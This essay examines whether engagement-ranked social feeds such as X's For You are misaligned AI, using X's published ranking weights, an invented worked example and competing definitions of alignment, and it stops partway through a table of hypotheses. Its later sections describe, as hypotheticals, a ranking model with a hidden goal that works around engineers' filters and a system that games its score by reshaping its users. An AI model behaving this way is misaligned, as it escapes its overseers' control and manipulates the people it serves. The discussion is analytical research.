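# Are recommendation systems already misaligned AI, and what evidence would settle it?

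## How does a recommendation system choose what to show, and who calls it misaligned?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user of a service. Netflix uses one to fill its home page, and online shops use them to suggest purchases. This dispute is about the ones that run the feeds of social platforms, such as the "For You" tab on X, Facebook's Feed, YouTube's home page and TikTok's stream of short videos. A platform holds far more posts than anyone could view, so it needs a rule for what to show first. The simplest rule is to list posts from followed accounts in order of time, which produces a chronological feed. Most large platforms now open on a ranked feed instead. Machine-learning models predict how the user will respond to each post, and the posts with the best predicted response go to the top.

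Recommendation systems choose what to show based mostly on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Some AI researchers, and more recently some AI executives, call the resulting feeds "misaligned", a term from AI safety research for a system that pursues something other than what people want from it. Others reply that a feed does what its operator (the company that builds and runs it) wants, and that users who dislike the result disagree with the company. Both sides rely on claims about how feeds work internally, and much of that information is now public for one large platform.

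### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X has published the code that ranks its For You feed. Outsiders have learned about Facebook's and TikTok's formulas largely from leaked documents that newspapers analysed. Digests in the style of *The Batch*, such as *How Facebook Fills the Feed* and *What Makes TikTok Tick*, summarise those documents.

When a user opens the For You tab, the software fetches that person's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidates from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and from a search across everyone else's posts, as X (2026) explains in the notes to its code. For the search, one neural network converts the user's history into a long list of numbers, and a second network converts each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A high total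 marks a post as a likely match. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

A larger model ranks the remaining posts. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, which X adapted from the language model Grok-1. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will take actions such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it, opening the author's profile, muting the author or reporting the post. X's notes of May 2026 list fifteen such actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted blog walk-through, counts about sixty predictions in the code of August 2026, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The model scores each post using only the user's history, not the other candidates.

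The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

Score = (weight₁ × P(action₁)) + (weight₂ × P(action₂)) + …

Several hand-set rules adjust each post's total score. According to JOPR, a second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The system can also move one post from a little-known author up to the middle of the feed, to give new accounts some chance of reaching an audience. It then runs a final check on the fifty highest-scoring posts for spam, violence and other rule-breaking, and shows thirty-five, sometimes reordered so that advertisements appear next to suitable posts.

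### How a weight changes the feed

The weights on predicted actions matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, which the user will probably like but not comment on. Post B is a provocative political claim. A like has a weight of 1, and a tap of the "not interested" button has a weight of −20.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score if a reply weighs 2 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
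|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

With a reply weight of 2, the photograph scores twice as high as the political claim. With a weight of 10, the political claim ranks first. The order flips at a weight of about 5.3, where the political claim's advantage in replies (0.03 times the weight) makes up for its deficit of 0.16 on the other two actions. Someone at the company can therefore reverse the ranking by editing one number, without any change in the user or the model's predictions.

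X was slow to publish the weights in its ranking formula. Its first release came on 20 January 2026, after Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the code and to repeat the release every four weeks, as quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Developers who went through that release found the formula but not the weights, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026). The next major update came nearly four months later, on 15 May. It added a small pre-trained version of the ranking model that outsiders can run, but it gave only the signs of the weights: positive for actions such as likes and shares, negative for blocks, mutes and reports. X released the numerical values in August 2026, along with much more code. That release was ten to fifteen times the size of the earlier code, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources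 Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the weights, and the main ones match the figures in other write-ups, apart from rounding.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click | 0.4 |
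| Viewing time, per second | 0.004 |
| Visit the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

As JOPR explains, the weights multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will take a given action, and reports are very rare. Social Media Today mistakenly presented the weights as points per action, which would make one report cancel 468 likes. Suppose (the probabilities are again invented) that a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it. The chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts 0.023, so the two roughly cancel.

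X's engineers also explain in a comment above the weights, cited by both JOPR and Foreground Digital, that the numbers reflect how often people take an action as well as how much X values it. So the table does not show that X values a copied link forty times as much as a like. This also makes weights from different years hard to compare. In *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, ernests reports that when the company, then still called Twitter, first published ranking code in 2023, a like weighed 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. The weight for a reply has since dropped to 5, which might mean that X now values replies less, or only that a new model's predictions are scaled differently.

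Published code can also establish only so much. Commenters on Slashdot pointed out that nobody outside X can confirm that the site runs the public version. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether the release brings much clarity, since the Grok model's role remains unclear. X says it has removed every hand-built feature from the system. As a result, whatever the ranking model has learned to associate with a reply or a share is now in its parameters, and reading the source code won't reveal it.

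### Testing and retraining

Operators choose weights largely by experiment. In an A/B test, engineers randomly assign users to the current feed or an altered one, then compare what the two groups do over days or weeks. Weights suit such tests because they are easy to change. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026) found that in the May code, engineers could adjust them on the live service. The August code documents one such adjustment in full. X raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow the user and whom the user follows back, to encourage conversation between people who know each other.

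The company's aims also enter the system through the measure of success it chooses for its tests. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, operators tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits per day because those figures represent attention they can sell to advertisers. A ranking formula may give very little weight to viewing time, as X's appears to, while the engineers who set its weights keep whichever version holds people on the site longest. Determining what a feed is optimised for therefore requires examining both the formula and the tests, and X has published only the formula.

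Users respond to the feed, the platform logs their responses, and engineers train the next version of the model on those logs. The logs cover only what the feed displayed, so they contain little evidence that anyone would have wanted the kinds of posts the old model ranked low. The lift for little-known authors partly remedies this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that this feedback loop can also train a system to change its users, but that claim needs separate evidence.

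### Why "engagement maximiser" is only roughly right

X's formula doesn't only reward engagement, although people on both sides of the argument often describe feeds as maximising it. Four of the actions in the table count against a post, and users take each of them to see less of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 release because it lets users improve their feeds by teaching the system what they don't want. Meta offers similar controls on its app Threads, where hiding a post also limits others like it, according to Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*.

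Operators also judge content directly. X's May release included classifiers that sort posts by category and detect spam and rule violations. One developer's reading of that code, *x-algo*, describes a set of Grok models that assess posts separately from the model that predicts engagement. Surveys are a third source. X's August code reserves the twelfth slot in the feed for an occasional survey question, so X can ask people what they think of their feed, but this doesn't show that the answers affect the ranking.

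These signals correct the ranking only when people press the buttons, and most people don't. A user who regrets spending an hour arguing with strangers, but muted nobody, leaves a record of replies that looks like enthusiasm. "Engagement-based ranking" is the safer description because the order depends on a weighted sum of predicted behaviour, with penalties for some behaviours and additional rules applied on top.

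### Four things that can come apart

A feed involves a chain of four things, which lets us say more exactly what might be misaligned with what.

User welfare is how well off users are by some stated standard, which may be the satisfaction they report, the preferences they would hold after reflection, or their well-being. The operator's goal is mostly revenue and growth for a listed company, but may include other things for an owner-run one. The objective is the quantity that engineers train a model, or tune a ranking, to increase. The behaviour is what the finished system shows people.

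A gap between user welfare and the operator's goal is a conflict of interest. The Knight Institute's essay on tuning asserts one when it calls feeds "good for advertisers first and users second". A plainer example is the boost that Twitter's 2023 code gave to paying subscribers' posts. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, it could double a post's score among people who didn't follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. The boost helps to sell subscriptions, but it is hard to see what readers gain from it.

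A recommendation system's objective is misspecified when it differs from the operator's goal. Companies cannot measure, post by post, whether a user will still value the service in two years, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Replies are a proxy for interest, but people also reply when they are furious. If an operator that wants loyal users gives replies more weight, fills the feed with quarrels and drives people away, it has failed at its own goal. People dispute whether something like this happened after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018.

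The third gap, inner misalignment, is between the objective engineers trained a model on and what the trained model in effect pursues. The model would have to push systematically towards something its training objective did not reward, so ordinary prediction errors don't count. For instance, it might learn to favour a pattern that went along with replies in the old logs, and keep favouring it after it no longer predicts replies.

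Externalities fall outside the chain because they affect people who are neither the operator nor the user. A false rumour that spreads on a platform can harm the person it is about, even if that person has no account there, every reader enjoyed it and the company made money.

A person cannot tell from an unpleasant feed alone which of these gaps produced it, yet the remedies differ and can work against each other. Better engineering closes the gap between a company's goal and the objective its system optimizes. But if the company's goal conflicts with users' welfare, the same engineering makes users worse off because the feed serves that goal more effectively.

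### Who says feeds are misaligned

In their 2019 essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon made an early and detailed case that recommendation systems are misaligned. They published it on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out where effort and money do the most good. They argued that the big platforms optimise for what is easy to measure, such as clicks, time spent and daily active users, and that these metrics are only weakly correlated with what users care about. They said an aligned recommender would serve what people would want to do if they had more information and more time to deliberate. They imagined a feed that takes instructions such as "become more physically fit" and adjusts its suggestions, or one that sends users a monthly summary of how they spent their time and lets them set a different mix.

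Their estimate of the stakes is much less certain than it looks. They put the use of Facebook, YouTube and Netflix at about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year, and assumed that an aligned system would make that time 1% better. On that assumption, current systems lose a million quality-adjusted life years annually (each is a year of life in full health). The hours come from company figures, but the 1% is a guess, and Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the essay's numbers meant anything.

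The essay also listed damage to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation as effects of these systems. After a reader objected, the two added a correction in October 2021 saying that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". They said their main argument still held, and on its own terms it does, because it rests on the promise of research into better recommenders and on what that research might teach about more capable AI. But the essay is not evidence that feeds have done damage, which matters to anyone who wants to cite it for that claim.

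Vendrov and Nixon also placed fairly little blame on the companies. They argued that recommenders are not aligned already because the research is hard and its benefits would spill over to competitors, so no single firm invests enough. They expected the industry to adopt a method quickly once someone showed it was practical and profitable. On this view, the problem lies mostly in the objective. The Knight Institute's essay traces the problem further back, to the business of selling attention, and a company in that business might have little use for such a method.

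Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known recent version of the charge in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay that cites social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI. He wrote that the algorithms are superb at keeping people scrolling and understand their short-term preferences, but that they work by exploiting something in the brain that overrides what people want in the long term. On X the same year, he called algorithmic feeds the first misaligned AIs at scale. The essay as a whole is a hopeful account of the approach of digital superintelligence. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi complained that it reassures readers about a future that is not safe by default.

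Altman says the models are good at predicting what people want, but the feed serves the wrong wants. Like Vendrov and Nixon, he judges the system by its users' interests and not its operator's, so a feed could count as misaligned in his sense even if it did exactly what its owner asked. His remark is a prominent executive's diagnosis and adds no new evidence, and its claim about the brain would need support from studies of users.

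Researchers have since used the word "misalignment" in empirical work. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the feed whose code X had just made public.

OpenAI soon became an operator too. On 30 September 2025 it released Sora, a social app with a feed of AI-generated videos, and said at the same time that it was worried about doomscrolling, addiction and isolation (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*).

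## Whose goals must a system serve to count as aligned?

A feed is aligned or misaligned relative to someone's goals, so two people can agree on everything it does and still disagree about whether it is aligned. OpenAI, for example, was worried for the people who would use Sora, while an investor might have worried about whether the feed would make money.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) reduces the problem to two questions: what are we aligning, and with what? For a feed, we could be aligning the trained model, the ranking formula, or the whole service with the company behind it. We could be aligning it with the designers' intentions, the users' interests or the good of society. No single group now controls the definition of "AI alignment". The paper reports that the phrase first appeared around 2016, in research on highly advanced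 future systems, and that academics and companies later took it up for other purposes.

An invented case lets us compare the definitions on the same facts. A platform ranks posts by predicted engagement, and its engineers give replies more weight. Over the next three months, people spend 4% more time on the site and advertising revenue grows. Political quarrels take up more of the feed. When asked, most users say they would like fewer quarrels, but they keep replying to them. A false rumour about a shopkeeper who has no account spreads widely, and she loses customers as a result. The software has no bugs, and its predictions are as accurate as before.

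The executives then learn all this. In one version of the story, they are content and keep the new weight. In the other, they are dismayed, because they had raised the weight hoping to build a service that people would be glad to use.

### Judging by what the designers wanted

Under the narrowest common definition, an AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals its designers want it to. People who use this definition distinguish alignment from two other things.

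Lack of capability can be mistaken for misalignment. A translation program that writes clumsy French may be built for exactly the goal its makers want and do it badly. Likewise, a feed that shows wedding videos to someone who has just divorced has probably made a poor prediction. Before calling a system misaligned in this sense, one has to rule out that it couldn't do better. That is easy in the invented case, because an engineer can turn the weight back down, and showing fewer quarrels takes no extra skill. Lack of capability also can't explain behavior that gets worse because a system is more capable, and a cruder model, worse at guessing which political post will provoke which user, would probably have caused fewer quarrels.

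A system can be aligned with its designers' wishes without doing any good. If it faithfully carries out the wishes of malicious designers, it is aligned in this sense and very dangerous. Making AI beneficial is a larger problem, which includes deciding whose values AI should serve at all.

By this standard, the feed with contented executives is aligned and the feed with dismayed executives is misaligned, because the dismayed executives wanted replies as a means to a service people valued, and pursuing replies did not produce one. The same distinction matters throughout the debate about real platforms. If their designers set out to show people what suits them and picked clicks as a convenient measure, feeds are a clear case of misalignment. If the designers only wanted attention, it is hard to see feeds as a case at all. Only evidence about what the companies wanted can decide between the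 two.

Jha and colleagues describe a looser version of this definition, called Task Reliability, under which an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. The wedding videos count as misalignment on this version. So two engineers who both judge a feed by the designers' intentions can still disagree about whether an ordinary bad recommendation is misalignment. The same paper also distinguishes harm from incompetence from harm from misdirected competence, and the invented case includes both. The rumour spread partly because the model can't tell true posts from false ones, while the quarrels spread because it is good at predicting replies.

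In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined "intent alignment" as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns motives rather than results, so a system that tries and fails is still aligned. His stock example of a misaligned system is one that wants lots of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

Ranking software fits this definition awkwardly. A human assistant whose job was to get conversations going, and who was trying to do what the boss wanted, would stop on seeing that the boss was appalled by the quarrels that followed. The feed keeps ranking posts the same way until somebody edits the weight. Read strictly, nothing in it is trying to do what the executives want, even in the version where they are content, because the number it sorts by just happens to match their wishes. Judging whether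 feeds are aligned therefore requires reading "trying" loosely, as optimising for something, and then the answer again depends on what the executives had in mind.

### Operators, and everyone else

In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) object that Christiano's definition would count a system as aligned even if its operator wants something that badly harms other people. They say a system is in *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others. It is in *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everybody it affects.

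Korinek and Balwit illustrate this with a man called Mark, who builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network. It sharply increases political polarisation. They give two versions of the story, in which the software and the polarisation could be identical. In the first, Mark finds out and doesn't change course. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of social alignment only, because the system achieved the goal he gave it. In the second, Mark is dismayed. This is also a classic failure of direct alignment, because he specified too narrow a goal and didn't foresee the side effects.

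In their account, direct alignment can fail at any of three steps. The operator has to work out what they want, convey it to the system, and have the system turn it into the right actions. Mark's dismay comes from a failure at the first step. If he had known that he wanted friendly conversation, but his engineers' code counted replies from automated accounts as conversation, the failure would have been at the second step. If the model mispredicted replies, the failure would be at the third. They note that some researchers would not count this last kind as a failure of alignment.

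The paper leaves out a third Mark, who is probably more common than the other two. He is dismayed, but he keeps the system running because changing it would cost money. Korinek and Balwit observe that one can translate back and forth between an agent's goals and its actions. If we infer Mark's goals from his conduct, he wanted revenue more than calm, and his feed is directly aligned after all. But critics of engagement ranking reject the same inference about users when they deny that a person who keeps replying to quarrels must want quarrels. They need a reason to treat the two cases differently. A fair one is that a user decides in half a second, whereas a company has months, data and staff to help it decide, so its conduct is better evidence of a considered choice.

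The social half of the definition raises a different difficulty because society may not have a preference. Suppose three readers vote on what a feed should contain more of. The first ranks news first, then friends, then entertainment. The second ranks friends first, then entertainment, then news. The third ranks entertainment first, then news, then friends. News beats friends, friends beat entertainment, and entertainment beats news, each by two votes to one. There is no winner, although each reader has a clear ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem applies generally to rules for combining individual preferences, unless one person dictates the outcome.

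Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker standard. A system is socially aligned if its choices respect the rankings on which there is broad agreement, and misaligned if they go against them. These rankings can be incomplete, since society may agree that A is better than both B and C while having no view on B against C. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to ruin a shopkeeper with a falsehood, so the invented feed is socially misaligned on that count. There may be no verdict on the quarrels, because plenty of people think that rough political argument is healthy. Much of what people say about feeds and politics also lacks broad agreement.

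Social misalignment also includes harm to users. Korinek and Balwit treat a system that tricks consumers into a purchase as imposing costs on others. Calling a feed "socially misaligned" can thus mean that it exploits its own users or that it harms people who never open the app, so it helps to ask which is meant.

Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* (2022) applied the concepts of direct and social alignment to Twitter while Elon Musk was negotiating to buy it. The brief said Twitter's recommender "seems to be in direct alignment" because it was very effective at keeping users engaged, while the company's efforts at social alignment had brought mixed results. But success at engagement shows direct alignment only if the operator wanted engagement. The same brief quotes Musk as saying that buying Twitter "is not a way to make money". If he meant it, the recommender could have stopped being directly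 aligned on the day the company changed hands, even if its code stayed the same.

### Bringing in the users

The definitions so far treat users either as a resource for designers or as part of society. *What are you optimizing for* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) treats them as a separate group. It starts from the value alignment problem, which is to make a system's behaviour fit the values of its principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. It then defines the "recommender alignment problem" as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole.

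The first example Stray and colleagues give is clickbait. Early recommenders often showed people whatever they were most likely to click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles over good content. Designers responded by measuring how long a reader stayed on a page before coming back, and later trained classifiers on examples people had labelled clickbait. This problem was comparatively easy because almost nobody wanted the outcome. Readers got bad articles and presumably trusted the company's links a little less. Even so, Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

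The reply weight in the invented case is harder to judge because the parties want different things. Stray and colleagues deliberately don't rank the parties' claims, so their framework produces a list of verdicts, in this case that the feed serves at least the designers who are content with it and fails its users. They mention one attempt to turn such a list into a decision. A volunteer food-delivery service had drivers, donors, recipients and staff each build a model of their own preferences. A Borda count then combined the models' rankings, giving an option more points the higher each model ranked it. The project's team reported that the results were better distributed and that participants thought the new system fairer. But a voting rule can't create agreement, and in the three-reader example above, a Borda count gives every option the same score.

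Researchers who build recommenders now use "alignment" to mean serving either the platform's goals or the user's. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) offers a method for platforms such as mission-driven news publishers, which want their recommendations to reflect an editorial aim like diversity. The paper contrasts this with the user-centred approach of most earlier work. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* takes the user's own values as the standard when it describes X's feed as growing misaligned. Vendrov and Nixon also judge by the user, and their examples of better-aligned systems include a feed that partly aims for the emotional state a person wants and filters out text likely to make them angry. Both approaches are reasonable, but they would change the same feed in opposite ways if a publisher "aligned" it by adding articles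 that readers find infuriating and important, as it could.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between what algorithmic systems optimise and what people want, need or value, whatever the operator intends. Lerman calls it "functional, not intended", meaning that the systems perform as designed. She attributes the mismatch to three sources. First, clicks and replies mostly record fast, automatic reactions, which are easier to predict than considered judgements. Second, the system's recommendations shape the behaviour it learns from next. Third, across millions of people, these loops produce effects that no single recommendation would, such as hostility between political groups.

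Lerman explicitly distinguishes this from prediction error. A system that perfectly predicted which posts would engage people, and showed them those posts, would have succeeded at its task but would still be misaligned. More of the wrong data wouldn't help. Her verdict on the invented feed is the same whether its executives are content or dismayed. This makes the definition much easier to apply, because nobody has to establish what happened in a boardroom.

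Lerman's definition is vague, however, about which human interests count. "Want, need or value" covers three standards that conflict in ordinary life. Someone scrolling at midnight may want another quarrel, need sleep and value civility. The definition also sets no threshold for how large a mismatch has to be. Lerman also makes causal claims about polarisation and adolescent mental health, while acknowledging that researchers still debate social media's causal role in the latter. One can accept the definition while rejecting these claims or waiting for better evidence on them.

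### "The feed is fine, it's the company that is misaligned"

Many people who dislike feeds think that calling them misaligned AI excuses their owners. In their view, a feed that earns its owner money is doing its job, and if the result is bad for users, the wrong goals belong to the company or the market that rewards it.

There is a good case that recommendation systems serve the goals of the companies that run them. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, engagement is closely aligned with product and business goals under any business model, because nobody uses a system that produces no engagement. Mazzucato and Strauss (2024) say big technology firms maximise shareholder value by maximising engagement. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* treats the corporation itself as the machine that needs governing. The corporation exists to raise its stock price, and the people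 nominally in charge are paid partly in stock options, so they have the same reward function as the thing they supervise. O'Reilly's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* places "misalignment" between a company's economic incentives and society's interests, with little role for the software. On this view, looking for a technical fault in a feed would miss the main problem.

One reply is that operators want more than engagement. A company that hopes to be in business in ten years needs users who trust it and come back, and a ranking formula can increase the time users spend on the platform this quarter at the expense of both. Mazzucato and Strauss themselves grant that short-term profits often override longer-term business objectives. If the executives didn't realise they were making that trade, the system's objective was misspecified by the company's own standard, and the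 objection fails. But if they knew and chose the short-term profits, the reply doesn't answer the objection.

Retention is also an imperfect measure of how well a system serves its users. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that even frameworks meant to capture long-term value mostly measure it by retention or sustained engagement, which they treat as proxies for satisfaction. But people also stay on a network because their friends are there. A company could meet its retention goals with users who wish they could leave, so a feed that served its owner's long-term goals perfectly might still serve its users badly.

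A second reply is that recommendation systems are presented as serving their users, so they can fail those users even while serving the company that runs them. If a financial adviser earns commission from fund companies and steers clients into expensive funds, we say that he failed his clients, even though he served whoever paid him, because he presented himself as acting for them. The label "For You" on a tab similarly suggests that the feed serves the user. Technical work on alignment also considers the user's point of view. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, described models that give untruthful or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users", a line that Jha and colleagues quote. It would be odd to apply this standard to chatbots but rule it out for feeds.

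The strength of this argument depends on whether the operator of a feed takes on a duty to its users, as an adviser does to a client, which is a question of ethics and perhaps of law. Someone who presses the original objection can accept the duty and say that the company, rather than the system, broke it.

The last reply is that under a definition based only on the goals of designers or operators, any obedient system would count as aligned, however much harm it did. This is true, but it doesn't refute the definition, because those who use it accept the consequence and keep a separate word for systems that do good. The danger is that a company could announce that its recommender is well aligned, correctly in the narrow sense, and leave the public thinking that it is good for them.

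The objection seems right about disobedience. In the version with contented executives, the owner still controls the software, and it is misleading to suggest otherwise. But the objection is wrong if it means that the software can be left alone. Korinek and Balwit argue that when an operator doesn't comply with social norms, society has more reason to impose norms directly on its AI systems. These systems can be easier to inspect than people. For example, it is easier to establish whether a lending algorithm is biased than it was to establish whether individual loan officers were. Even if the company is at fault, the ranking formula may be the best place to correct the problem.

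### Cigarettes, television and bestseller lists

Even if designer-based definitions count too few systems as misaligned, user-based ones may count too many. They could include cigarettes, which make money for their manufacturers but kill many of the people who buy them. They could also include television, since many people say they watch more of it than they later think they should have, as Stray and colleagues point out. If every product that falls short of its users' interests is misaligned, then Sam Altman's description of feeds as the first misaligned AIs at scale means only that they are bad products that contain AI.

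Lerman comes close to accepting the wide use. She extends functional misalignment to simple popularity rankings without personalisation, citing the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked them by earlier downloads. A few songs got most of the downloads, but they were different songs on different copies of the same site, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its popularity. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking can go wrong without advanced AI, but extending the term this far means that a newspaper's bestseller list could also count as misaligned.

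One way to keep the word "misaligned" useful is to apply it only to things that pursue an objective by adjusting to the person they affect. A cigarette is the same whoever smokes it. Its manufacturer does adjust, but over years and through human decisions. Television is an intermediate case, because schedulers study the ratings and change the programmes, but slowly and with one schedule for everybody. A feed adjusts for each person every time they open the app. Brookings adds that editors in older media chose stories under professional norms about accuracy and public interest, while the recommender that replaced them has no understanding of truth. A good editor might notice that a story was a lie, but nobody has that chance when a feed ranks stories by a sum of predicted clicks and replies.

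On this narrower use, a rough way to check whether "misaligned" means more than "harmful" is to see whether users end up worse off as the system gets better at its objective. Lerman expects this of engagement ranking, arguing that better prediction within a misaligned objective may speed up the misalignment. A map app that gives poor directions serves its users better as it improves at its task, so its failings are of a different kind. The line is still not sharp. The check would group a slot machine whose software tunes itself to each gambler with a feed, which seems correct.

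A user-based definition also needs a baseline, because no product gives people everything they would want on reflection. Most viewers would presumably prefer YouTube's recommendations to a random selection from its library, so the system serves them well by that standard. It may do poorly compared with the feed they would design for themselves if they had enough time and full information. A chronological feed is a baseline somewhere between these two. Anyone who calls a feed misaligned with its users has chosen one of these baselines, usually without saying which.

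### Can a ranking model have goals?

All but the loosest of these definitions refer to what a system pursues or optimises for. It may seem silly to say that a feed has goals, since it is just a series of matrix multiplications followed by a sort.

The usual definition of having a goal requires very little. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. That description is often useful for a walking robot but rarely for a rock. In a slightly fuller version of the idea, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour, whether or not it has feelings or an inner life. This typically happens when the system heads for the same state in many different situations and returns to it after a disturbance.

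By this test, the answer depends on how much of the system behind the feed we are judging. The ranking model alone has at most the goal of predicting accurately what users will do, not of getting them to reply. If an engineer reversed the sign of every weight in the formula, the unaltered model's predictions would fill the feed with the posts each user was most likely to mute or report.

Describing the system by its goal becomes useful once the system includes the formula and the sort. Knowing that "it puts the posts with the most expected engagement on top" helps predict tomorrow's feed better than inspecting the parameters does. The description becomes more useful still when the system also includes the retraining and the experiments. Suppose the company in the invented case bans political quarrels. A few weeks later the feed might be full of celebrity feuds, because people reply to those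 too. Somebody who thought of the system as seeking replies would have predicted this change, which a list of last month's top posts would not reveal. But this larger system includes the engineers who decide which experiments to keep. The more clearly a feed has goals, the more of the company it includes, which is part of why it is so hard to settle whether to blame the software or the firm.

For a model to be inner misaligned, it must also make sense to say that the model itself has a goal other than accurate prediction. Suppose a model still gives high scores to posts in capital letters, though they no longer draw many replies. This can be described as a learned correlation that is now out of date, and saying that the model "wants" capital letters predicts nothing more. Retraining on fresh logs would normally remove the error.

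Attributing a hidden goal to a ranking model would begin to help explain its behaviour if the model compensated when engineers blocked one route to that goal. If they filtered out posts in capital letters and the model, without being rewarded for it in training, began to favour posts full of exclamation marks and then videos of people shouting, it would be hard to avoid saying that it had a hidden goal. The concept therefore applies to ranking models in principle. But the charge is hard to establish, and the accounts of misaligned feeds by Korinek and Balwit, Stray and colleagues, and Lerman don't depend on it, because they criticise the objective that people chose.

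### The verdicts on the invented feed

The reply weight, the quarrels and the rumour are the same in both of the right-hand columns. Only the executives' attitude differs.

| Definition | Whose goals count | Executives content | Executives dismayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues its designers' goals | Designers | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Task Reliability (Jha and colleagues) | Developers | Aligned, apart from poor predictions | Misaligned |
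| Intent alignment (Christiano), read loosely | Operator | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Direct alignment (Korinek and Balwit) | Operator | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Social alignment (Korinek and Balwit) | Everyone affected | Misaligned over the rumour, perhaps no verdict on the quarrels | The same |
| Recommender alignment (Stray and colleagues) | Users, designers and society | Aligned with designers, misaligned with users, and with society over the rumour | Misaligned with all three |
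| Functional misalignment (Lerman) | People, by what they want, need or value | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Inner misalignment | None: the standard is the training objective | No sign of it | No sign of it |

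## What would count as evidence either way?

The invented feed was easy to judge because the story specified what the executives wanted and how users felt about the result. People dispute both for real feeds, so they have to use surveys, experiments and company records to establish whether a feed makes users worse off and, if so, why.

### Four hypotheses

Users may be about as well off with the current feed as with any other the company could realistically build. On this hypothesis, some users complain because some people complain about every service.

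If users do lose out, the reason could be a conflict of interest, where the company earns more when users do worse and its feed serves the company. It could also be a misspecified objective, where the company would also prefer a different result but tuned the ranking to a metric that doesn't produce it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a pure case of the second problem, in which a platform tries only to make its users happy but fails because it infers what they want from what they do.

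The feed could also meet its objective in an unintended way, by changing its users. Suppose engineers score a system on how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that the system can raise its score either by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict, for instance by driving away people whose tastes are hard to guess. The engineers wanted only the first, but the score rewards both. Krueger and colleagues class this as a problem of specification, which makes it a special case of a misspecified objective, but it deserves separate treatment because it would leave different evidence. It also differs from inner misalignment, since the system pursues exactly the objective its engineers gave it.

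If there is no material gap, the other three hypotheses have no harm to explain. But those three can all be true of one feed. A company might set out to sell attention at its users' expense, choose a metric that drives those users away, and end up with a system that raises the metric partly by changing their tastes. If the system raises the metric in a way the company didn't intend, that also becomes a conflict of interest once the company discovers it, sees that it harms users and keeps it for the money. Different effects of the same feed can also have different explanations. For example, clickbait might be a mistake while late-night scrolling is part of the business plan. So it is better to test the hypotheses on one effect at a time than on "the algorithm" as a whole.

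| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
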